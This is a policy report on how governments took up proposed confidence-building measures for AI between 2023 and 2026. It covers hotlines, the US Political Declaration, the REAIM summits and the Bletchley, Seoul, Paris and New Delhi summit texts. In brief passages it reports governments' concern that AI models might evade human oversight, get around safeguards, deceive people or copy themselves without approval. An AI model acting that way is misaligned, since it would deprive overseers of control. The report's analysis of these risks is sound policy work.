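# Government uptake of proposed AI confidence-building measures, 2023–2026

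## What confidence-building measures are and which were proposed for AI

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a voluntary step, short of a binding arms-control treaty, that states take to lower the risk of conflict by making their intentions or actions clearer to each other. Examples include hotlines between leaders and advance notice of military exercises. The practice took shape during the Cold War, and since 2021 researchers, AI companies and United Nations bodies have published lists of such measures for AI. This report calls these lists catalogs. Uptake means what governments did about a proposed measure, whether or not the proposal was their reason for doing it.

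Confidence-building measures (CBMs) rely on the interest even enemies share in avoiding unintended war. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, describes this interest in the United States and the Soviet Union after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The paper was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Both governments thought war possible, but wanted any war to result from a deliberate decision, not an accident or a misunderstanding. CBMs do little beyond serving that interest. They don't resolve the underlying dispute, and they cannot restrain a government that has decided to attack.

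Arms control goes further than CBMs because states agree to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the two by method, saying that CBMs rely on transparency and cooperation while arms control relies on agreed limits. The two overlap slightly, since some CBMs also set limits. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ioana Puscas sorts existing CBMs into things to do (exchange information, name contact points, consult) and things to avoid. The second group includes caps on the size of military exercises, though states have agreed to such caps less often in multilateral talks than to the other kinds of CBM. The word "voluntary" can also mislead, because the best-known Cold War measures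 were signed agreements that used the word "shall" throughout. They differed from arms control in that they did not require any state to give up weapons.

### Two Cold War examples

The Washington–Moscow hotline was meant to prevent an accident, a miscalculation or a mistaken fear of surprise attack from setting off a nuclear war before the two leaders could reach each other. According to the historical note that accompanies the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), both governments had proposed better communications before the Cuban missile crisis, but the Soviet proposal was part of a general disarmament program that Moscow would not split up. In December 1962, two months after the crisis, the United States proposed a link between capitals as a standalone measure. Negotiators in Geneva signed the memorandum on June 20, 1963.

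Each government had to keep its end of the link working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The annex is almost entirely technical. It specifies a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and teleprinters rather than telephones at both ends. Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English, so each side had to supply the other with four sets of machines for its own language, plus a year's spare parts. The two governments sent encryption tapes through their embassies. Under the annex, the Soviet Union paid the cable rent from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid it from Washington to London, and they split the rent between London and Helsinki.

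On the day the Washington–Moscow hotline agreement was signed, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". The United States used the hotline during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to keep Moscow from misreading the American fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. The hotline carried messages again during the 1973 war, and the two governments agreed to modernize it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

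The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a lower level of command. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, aircraft flew past at close range, and both sides made threatening movements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the agreement. A captain or pilot could blunder during a tense period, and the other side could mistake it for an act of war. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two navies signed in May 1972.

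The agreement required commanders operating near each other to steer clear of the other side's formations, keep surveillance ships at a safe distance, and signal their maneuvers with accepted international signals. They could not simulate attacks or shine lights on the other ship's bridge. Each navy also had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, and to pass information about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals. The two navies had to meet every year to review how the agreement was working.

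That annual meeting went ahead even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The naval historian David Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that in April 1980, four months after the invasion, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations against the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed within days. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was itself the means of seeking redress for violations, and that a delay might let the Soviets treat the accord as broken. The delegation went but skipped the lavish socializing, and its Soviet hosts repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

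John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that the agreement had worked, and in 1985 that incidents were far fewer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He spoke for only one of the two navies and gave no count, and the decline could have had other causes. His specific examples are better evidence that the agreement worked. When a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting and it stopped. When the Soviets complained about how American aircraft moved into formation with their bombers, the Americans changed their procedures.

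The United States and China have a much worse record with such measures. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a 2026 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The two countries also signed agreements on naval and air encounters in 1998 and 2014, but CNAS observes that incidents continued. These measures also depend on both governments being willing to talk during a crisis, which is harder to secure than a hotline or an agreement.

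### The catalogs

If an autonomous AI drone fires on another country's forces, that country has to guess whether anyone ordered the attack. A treaty banning certain software would be hard to check because outsiders can see a drone's behavior but not its programming. Horowitz and Scharre base much of the CNAS catalog on this visible behavior.

Their central proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on the 1972 accord, with rules of the road for autonomous ships and aircraft, notice of deployments in disputed areas, and possibly a hotline. Ideally the rules would enforce themselves. If every state announced that its autonomous systems would fire only when fired upon, no state would gain by shooting first. Around this proposal the catalog arranges cheaper and more specific measures:

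- public statements of principle, and a code of conduct for military AI
- talks between militaries, and Track II dialogues (meetings of academics and other experts who do not speak for their governments)
- openness about how militaries test AI systems, common testing standards, and shared civilian research on AI safety
- visible or electronic markings that show how autonomous a system is, and areas that autonomous systems stay out of
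- a commitment to keep humans in control of every nuclear launch decision, and a ban on uncrewed platforms that carry nuclear weapons

Governments and their armed forces would have to carry out nearly all of these measures. Horowitz and Scharre listed them for discussion, without advocating any of them, and acknowledged their drawbacks. Helping a rival test its military AI makes accidents less likely but may also give the rival better weapons. Rules of the road can collapse when a technology makes it advantageous to break them. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the old rules on stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves, so their commanders stopped following them. Cheating on the nuclear pledge, by contrast, would do little damage, because most states would sign only if they already meant to keep humans in charge. That makes the pledge easy to agree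 to but limits how much it would change behavior.

The second catalog, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), is the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, published in August 2023. Its 23 named authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face along with academics and think-tank researchers, none of them speaking for their employers. Some contributors to these catalogs later served in government. The proceedings name six measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie systems such as ChatGPT and can underlie many civilian and military products.

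| Measure | What it is | Who would carry it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis hotlines | A line on which rival governments can ask who or what caused an escalation and make their red lines clear | Governments |
| Incident sharing | Reports of accidents, near misses and dangerous model behavior, so that others can avoid a repeat | Companies among themselves, or an international body that collects reports |
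| Model, transparency and system cards | Documents that set out a model's intended uses, its limits and what testers found | Mainly companies |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Records or embedded signals that let people trace content to the AI system that made it | Companies; governments for their own diplomatic and security material |
| Collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises | Joint probing of models for dangerous abilities, and joint rehearsal of a crisis through a scenario | Companies and governments, with an international body as a possible host |
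| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Exchange of the examples and tests that developers use to make models refuse dangerous requests | Mainly companies |

The right-hand column is partly inferred from the discussion of each measure, since the proceedings state only that AI labs or "relevant government actors" could implement them. The division of labor matters a good deal for uptake because the hotline is the only measure that belongs to governments alone. For most of the others, a government's role would be to require, host or copy something that companies do.

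Another difficulty is that company measures build confidence between states only if foreign governments believe them. Shoker and colleagues concede that outsiders often cannot verify a system card, and that adversaries may have reasons to overstate or understate what their models can do. They also note that nobody had settled which model behaviors would count as an "incident", that ordinary image compression can strip out some watermarks, and that American export rules on weapons information restrict what testers may share with foreigners. On hotlines, they cite February 2023, when China's military refused a call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. They suggest that a hotline may be useful only once both sides share a view of the risks, which incident sharing and joint exercises could help to create.

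UNIDIR's study has the same title as the workshop proceedings but is meant for a wider audience, all UN member states. In it, Puscas listed ten possible measures. Several resemble those on the CNAS list: talks between militaries, a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, shared testing practice, and civilian safety research. Others are typical of the UN, such as encouraging every state to write a national AI strategy, opening up the legal review of new weapons, or creating a group of governmental experts on CBMs for AI. Governments would carry out most of the ten, which do not include a crisis hotline.

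This catalog differs from the others in that states rated its options. At a closed workshop in late May 2024, delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored each option from 1 to 4 on both political acceptability and likely impact. Publicly committing to a national AI strategy scored highest for acceptability, at 3.7, and 3.3 for impact. Regular military-to-military talks about scenarios that might escalate scored 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact. Agreeing on high-risk or unacceptable uses of AI scored highest for impact, at 3.6, but only 3.2 for acceptability. The new expert group scored lowest on both, with 2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact.

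These are small differences among a selected group of states, and Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently, but the ordering is plausible. Delegates preferred measures that a state can take alone or through dialogue to those that require a new institution. They also brought an older dispute from the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, among others, insist that CBMs must not replace a binding treaty, whereas the United Kingdom has argued that a treaty could not do what CBMs do. A government can therefore be wary of a measure it considers harmless, because accepting it might weaken the case for something stronger.

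Proposals from 2025 and 2026 are narrower, and most of them are about the United States and China. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) offered several options, including an official dialogue on military AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes CBMs the first stage of a hypothetical path to much stricter controls. At that stage, the two heads of state would issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy recommended addressing misuse by non-state actors first, including through CBMs to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents.

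The most detailed of the recent designs come from IAPS. Elmgren and Koh proposed a voluntary line between civilian agencies for sharing urgent technical facts about AI incidents, namely malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors and theft of a model by a third party. Attacks that one government blames on the other would go through other channels. One reason for a new line is that the existing defense telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Sarah Godek and Elmgren, proposes adding a standing forum where officials would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Both pieces appeared in 2026, after the two governments had announced talks on AI, so they are better read as advice on a process already under way than as proposals whose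 uptake one can trace from the start.

### Grading uptake

This report uses the following five grades of uptake because a yes or no would hide the stages between a measure that no government took up and one that has been used to send a message in a crisis. The grades were created for this report and do not appear in any of the catalogs.

- Ignored: no government publicly took the measure up.
- Discussed: officials raised it with other governments or in an official forum, and agreed nothing.
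- Stated: governments wrote it into a declaration, a pledge or another public text.
- Set up: governments created the arrangement itself, such as a line, an office or a procedure.
- Used: at least one government relied on the arrangement for its purpose.

The grades mean different things for different measures. A stated measure, such as a joint declaration, consists of words, so it is mostly complete once governments issue it. A working measure, such as a hotline or a joint test, needs people, procedures or exchanges of information. For these measures, "stated" is an early stage, because governments can praise the idea in a communiqué without setting anything up.

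For each measure, it also matters whether it joined only allies or also rivals, meaning states that prepare for possible conflict with each other. In AI, the main rivals are the United States and China. Allies can gain a lot from testing models together, but they were already unlikely to go to war over a misread signal. Participants in the UNIDIR workshop made a similar point, recalling that CBMs have historically been agreements between adversaries.

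The 1963 hotline gets the top grade on this scale, which is for measures that rivals have used with each other. Washington and Moscow discussed better communications in 1962, set up the link under a 1963 memorandum, and had used it in a crisis by 1967.

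## Statements on military AI: the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Public statements of principle are among the least demanding measures in the catalogs, and governments were issuing them for military AI by February 2023. That month, the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit produced a Call to Action, and the United States presented a Political Declaration it had written. Neither text is a treaty, so a government that endorses one supports it publicly without taking on any new legal duty.

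### The Political Declaration

Few states endorsed the first version of the Declaration, so the United States revised it to attract more endorsements. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), one of the main changes was dropping a reference to AI in nuclear command and control. Some states thought the passage treated nuclear weapons as legitimate. They seem to have objected to the weapons themselves rather than to keeping humans in charge of them.

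The revised version of November 2023, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, lists ten measures for militaries that develop or use AI. These are the most demanding:

- States should take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI within their obligations under international law.
- Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, including weapons.
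- Militaries should test AI systems rigorously, within well-defined uses and over the whole life of the system.
- Systems should have safeguards against failure, such as a way to disengage or deactivate one that behaves in ways nobody intended.

The other measures deal with bias, training, documentation and the care that personnel should take. They apply to far more than weapons. In their clause-by-clause commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that "military AI capabilities" include payroll software and tools for screening promotions. Shawn Steene was a Pentagon adviser who had worked on the Declaration.

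Much of the list restates what the Pentagon already did. Steene and Jenks illustrate the clause on senior oversight with a Pentagon directive that has senior officials review autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, before development and again before fielding. The clause on bias comes from the Pentagon's own AI ethics principles. The United States could therefore keep most of its promises without changing its practices, so new behavior would have had to come mainly from the other endorsers.

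A CBM should also let other states see something they could not see before, and the Declaration does little to achieve this. One clause calls for the methods, data and design of military AI to be transparent and auditable, but Steene and Jenks point out that this means transparent to a state's own defense personnel. The clause gives nobody outside that state's defense establishment a right to inspect them. In the final part, which is meant for other governments, endorsing states say they will publicize their commitment, "release appropriate information" about how they carry it out, and keep talking to each other, but each state decides how much information is appropriate.

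The number of states endorsing the Political Declaration grew quickly at first, then more slowly. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsers on November 1, 2023, and within two weeks the U.S. State Department (2023) counted 45 states besides the United States. By January 2024 the total was 51, including the United States, according to Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the CNAS catalog who had become a deputy assistant secretary of defense (DefenseScoop, *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration*, 2024). The total was 54 in March 2024 and 58 at the end of that year.

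The endorsers included most of the main American allies and some less expected states, such as Libya and the Dominican Republic. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) called these new signatories the most significant part of the revision, ahead of any change in wording. China, Russia and India did not endorse the declaration, and the *South China Morning Post* (2023) noted China's absence when the list appeared.

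On March 19 and 20, 2024, endorsing states held a first plenary to work on the text, with 161 representatives of 60 countries attending in person or online (University of Maryland, *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, 2024). South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands explained how they were turning the principles into policy. Pentagon staff presented their Responsible AI Toolkit, a public online guide for people who build or buy military AI. Participants repeatedly discussed biased data because it could lead a system to mistake civilians for combatants.

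Of the 60 governments, 46 had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). They formed three working groups for the following year. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered well-defined uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led the one on accountability, which covered training and documentation. Austria led the one on oversight, which included legal reviews and the role of senior officials. Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the aim was to show "this is not just a piece of paper". The governments planned a second plenary for 2025.

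The day before the first plenary opened, four outside researchers proposed in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) that the Declaration's signatories exchange red-teaming lessons and the results of model evaluations. Such results show another government what a model can do while revealing little about how its developers built it, so the researchers thought even wary militaries might share them. The exchange would have turned the Declaration from a statement into a working confidence-building measure, at least among friendly states. The plenary did not go beyond briefings and presentations.

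The groups were still active in October 2024, when a side event at the United Nations advertised their expert exchanges and training. The process stopped after the change of administration in January 2025, according to Just Security's February 2026 analysis, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. It is unclear what the three groups had finished by then.

### The REAIM summits

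The Declaration's meetings were private and for governments only. Middle powers ran the REAIM summits, which also included companies, academics and civil society. Each summit ended with a text for states to endorse.

| Summit | Outcome | Endorsing states | Attendance | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 60, by the host's count | People from 100 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
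| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 at the close, 63 later | 96 governments | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 later | 85 governments | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse |

The REAIM (2023) Call to Action asked for very little. Most of its 25 paragraphs acknowledge, recognize or welcome something. Its firmest commitment is to work to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when militaries use AI. It also invites states to write national strategies and share good practices. Even a government racing to field military AI could comfortably endorse its warning about timing, which is that adopting AI too late may put a military at a disadvantage and that adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm.

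Sources differ on how many countries endorsed the 2023 Call to Action. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra, put the number at more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), while *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, gives more than 50. Sources also conflict on China's position, which matters more than the exact total. A 2026 Reuters report implies that China never endorsed a REAIM text, but an earlier Reuters report, Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* (2024), and the RSIS commentary both identify China as a 2023 endorser. The Call to Action is therefore the only one of these texts that both the United States and China supported.

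The Seoul summit's text, the REAIM (2024) Blueprint for Action, was meant to be more practical. In it, states affirm that responsibility can never pass to a machine and commit to "further discussions" on testing, national oversight, training and exercises. The Blueprint also encourages legal reviews and "trust and confidence building measures", a term the Call to Action had not used, but it doesn't name any such measure. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 supporting states two days after the summit (*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, 2024), and SIPRI later counted 63.

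China, India and Israel attended the Seoul summit but declined to endorse the Blueprint. The organizers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. According to Just Security, China objected mainly to a passage on keeping humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. Two months later, China accepted a similar principle in a bilateral statement with the United States, so it may have objected to the forum or to the Blueprint's broader wording, which covered every action "critical to informing and executing" such decisions.

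### A Coruña, February 2026

The organizers postponed the third summit, planned for September 2025, by five months. During the delay, the United States reversed its position on the military AI resolutions that the Netherlands and South Korea had brought to the UN General Assembly. It had supported the first in 2024, but voted against the second in October 2025. The American delegation said the second resolution risked creating "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI and over American forces. The General Assembly adopted it that December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi joined the United States in opposing it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained.

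Pathways to Action, from the A Coruña summit, is the closest of the three REAIM summit texts to the catalogs. One paragraph lists voluntary confidence-building measures. States could share information on their policies and on how they conduct legal reviews, hold joint seminars and table-top exercises, and explore visits to each other's facilities. They could also consider "crisis-communication arrangements" to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. Other paragraphs call for legal reviews, testing, audit trails, incident reporting and a national contact official for responsible AI.

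However, the Pathways only "invite all stakeholders, as applicable", including companies and universities, to do these things. The Political Declaration is also non-binding, but it lists things that endorsing states "will" do.

News reports correctly gave 35 endorsers among the 85 governments at the A Coruña summit, but more states joined afterwards. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the undated official list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) names 45. If all 45 attended, just over half of the governments at the summit endorsed the text, compared with about two thirds in Seoul. Neither the United States nor China is on the list.

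Delegates gave reporters several reasons for the fall. Tension between the United States and its European allies made some governments wary of signing joint statements, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not.

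In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn add that governments unsure where they stand with Washington hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. The absences from Spain's list fit this explanation. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, are not on the list, though they co-sponsored the UN resolution in 2025 and so evidently had no objection to the subject. However, a UN resolution that arranges a meeting commits a government to less than the Pathways do, so Afina's explanation would also fit these four states.

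China's official readout of the summit does not explain why it refused to sign. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the head of the delegation, Li Chijiang, called for weapons to stay under human control and for the UN to play its role, and said China would not engage in an AI arms race. The same article summarizes a *Beijing Daily* reporter, Jin Liang, who gave reasons for China's refusal. Jin said that the principles were vague, that they could lock in the lead of Western countries, and that China needed room to develop its own systems. He also wrote that the United States and China both saw little value in signing a text without binding force. These reasons are hard to reconcile, since a vague, non-binding text would be unlikely to hold back Chinese research.

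The nuclear passage cannot fully explain China's position, because China still did not sign the Pathways, which left the passage out. China's stated preference for the UN fits its behavior better, since it did not oppose the General Assembly resolution, which had the same two sponsors as the first summit. The United States came closest to explaining its own position in its statement on the UN vote. That statement is consistent with a January 2026 AI strategy in which the Pentagon accepts "any lawful use" of AI and dismisses "utopian idealism".

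### Matching the clauses to the catalogs

The grades below cover only the Declaration and the three summit texts. Some of these measures got further elsewhere.

| Catalog item | Where it appears | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement of principles or code of conduct for military AI | All four texts | Stated; the United States and China both endorsed only the 2023 Call to Action |
| Government talks on military AI | The Declaration's plenary and working groups | Used among endorsers in 2024, then stopped |
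| Shared testing practice | The Declaration's assurance group; more generally in the Blueprint | Set up among endorsers in 2024, then stopped |
| Openness about legal reviews of weapons | The Pathways, which suggest sharing methods | Stated, without the United States or China |
| Table-top exercises | The Pathways | Stated, without the United States or China |
| Crisis hotline | The Pathways, as an arrangement to consider | Stated, without the United States or China |
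| Incident sharing between states | No direct match; the Pathways put incident reporting under national measures | Ignored |
| Rules of the road, markings and exclusion areas for autonomous systems | None of the four texts | Ignored |

The gap in the last row matters because rules for autonomous ships and aircraft were the center of the CNAS catalog. A state can test a drone at home before deploying it without another country's agreement, but a rule about how close the drone may come to another country's warship would have to be agreed with that country. None of these texts includes such a rule.

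The grade for the hotline is generous because the Pathways only ask states to consider crisis communication, and the two governments the hotline proposals were mainly aimed at did not endorse even that.

### What non-binding texts can do

After the Seoul summit, RSIS (2025) argued that a binding agreement on military AI might not come soon, if at all. In that case, managing the risks may depend on whether processes like REAIM can establish norms that deter bad behavior. On this view, the texts work slowly, by giving governments a shared vocabulary and a published standard, and by requiring states to explain any departure from that standard.

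Some of the record supports this. In three years the REAIM texts went from not mentioning CBMs, to encouraging them in general, to listing four kinds. The subject also kept wide support at the UN after the United States turned against it. In 2024, 159 states voted for the first resolution, which brought much of the Blueprint into the UN, and 167 voted for the second a year later.

Evidence that endorsing a text changed how any military tests or fields AI is harder to find. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described policies at the 2024 plenary, but they might well have written them without endorsing a text. Horowitz and Scharre saw the same weakness in a nuclear pledge.

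Horowitz and Kahn make a more modest case for continuing the summits. Many militaries are adopting AI with patchy rules or none, and they want to learn how to use it safely. Middle powers could use REAIM to teach each other, inviting the United States and China but not waiting for them. REAIM could also take over some of the training that the Political Declaration used to provide. That seems a sensible use of the summits, though it would make them mainly a safety program. However, the A Coruña meeting ended without any sign of whether a fourth summit would follow.

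An objection to non-binding declarations is that governments can abandon them as easily as they endorse them. The United States wrote the Political Declaration, recruited more than 50 governments to it and co-led one of its three working groups. A new administration then let the work lapse without having to withdraw from a treaty. More specific wording may also reduce support. Support was widest for the vague 2023 summit text and narrowest for the detailed 2026 one, but American policy changed in between, and three summits are too few to separate the two causes.

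Just before the A Coruña summit, Just Security warned that no major military power would be strongly engaged in the process unless China became more involved. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because three nuclear-armed states, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, later endorsed the outcome. The more serious problem for a confidence-building measure is that the rivals of several endorsing states are missing from Spain's list. It includes Ukraine but not Russia, Pakistan but not India, South Korea but not North Korea, and Armenia but not Azerbaijan. The closest it has to a pair of rivals is Greece and Türkiye, both NATO members.

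## Summit declarations that acknowledge shared AI risks

Rival governments did sign the same texts at a separate series of summits on civilian AI. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Each ended with a non-binding text. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts. At Bletchley they acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but the New Delhi text does not mention risk.

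### Why a shared statement of risk might matter

If an American or Chinese AI system broke into a foreign network without anyone ordering it to, the government responsible would want to explain that it was an accident, and the other government would have to decide whether to believe it. That is easier for a government that has already agreed publicly that such systems can act outside their operators' control. A shared statement of risk can therefore help governments set up working measures such as a hotline, which Shoker and colleagues thought might first need a common view of the risks.

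A rival can also learn about a government's interests from a statement. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could each see that the other feared an accidental war. If Beijing believes that Washington considers the best American models dangerous to Americans, it has some reason to expect caution from Washington, whatever it thinks of American intentions in general. But signing a statement requires almost no sacrifice. A minister can sign a warning abroad while the government at home pushes for the fastest possible development, and a rival will give more weight to what the government does at home.

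*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) comes closest to a confidence-building measure of this kind. Its agenda begins with identifying risks "of shared concern" and building a common scientific understanding of them, but it doesn't present this as a way to prevent conflict. It uses the word "confidence" only once, to refer to the public's confidence in AI systems.

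The summit texts also leave out military uses of AI, where states are most likely to misread each other. A note on the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) restricts it to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". None of the four texts describes one signatory using AI against another. They describe dangers from criminals, terrorists or the technology itself, which probably made the texts easier for rival states to sign.

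### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The Bletchley signatories were mainly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They traced its risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people want. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and AI amplifying disinformation. They wrote that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

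The commitments are much weaker than the warning, and none requires a government to share information with another. Governments resolved to keep cooperating to identify and understand these risks and, "as appropriate", to act on them. Each would develop its own policies, which could differ from country to country. They also agreed to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They said the companies that build the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

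The official list has the European Union and 28 states, among them the United States, China and the United Kingdom. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

Seoul produced two government texts. National leaders issued a short declaration on May 21, 2024, which the UK government (2024) published with the names of ten states and the EU. China was not among them. The longer and more useful document came from ministers the next day. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) no longer uses the word "catastrophic" but is far more exact about what could go wrong. Ministers recognized two kinds of severe risk:

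- A model could give meaningful help to non-state actors who want to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could evade human oversight. It might get around its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without human approval.

Ministers also planned to work with companies and academics to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. They hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit. Such thresholds would have been valuable to rivals as a common test for when a model had become dangerous enough to discuss. The ministers also planned to share evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes.

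Twenty-seven states and the EU signed the ministerial statement. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories, while China, Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign. The most detailed description of shared risk in the series therefore lacks the signature of China, one of the two main rivals. Most of the signatories were already on good terms with Washington, so for them the statement was more a plan for joint safety work than a way to reassure an adversary.

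### Paris and New Delhi

Unlike the earlier declarations, the statement from the AI Action Summit in Paris deals mostly with access to AI, market concentration, jobs and energy. Its results include a platform to support AI projects in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. In a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments launched there. The only risk they promise to address is the one AI poses to "information integrity". They do not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control, and the statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had planned to propose by then.

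The AI Action Summit (2025) lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories of its statement. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a later total of 64, including organizations. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The United States gave no immediate reason, according to a Reuters report by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill. Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would only sign what was in its national interest. The British government also said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

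The New Delhi declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) went further in the same direction, omitting the words "risk", "harm" and "safety" entirely. The signatories come nearest to a warning in a passage on secure and trusted AI, where they note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The Bletchley declaration has a very similar line, but it describes "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" as "especially urgent".

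The New Delhi signatories committed to almost nothing. They "take note" of something six times, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a playbook on training workers, and use the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages. A "Trusted AI Commons", which collects technical tools, benchmarks and good practice for anyone to use, might have some use for safety. The signatories recognized its development but did not promise to contribute to it.

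An Indian embassy's copy of the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact lists 87 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Costa Rica and Guatemala bring the total to 91, the figure given in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (February 24, 2026) and in the Indian government magazine New India Samachar (2026). The signatories include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, more pairs of adversaries than have signed any other summit text on AI, civilian or military.

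| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks named | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Information integrity | None |
| Wording on severe harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" | None | None |
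| Wording on loss of human control | "unintended issues of control" | Ability or tendency to "evade human oversight" | None | None |
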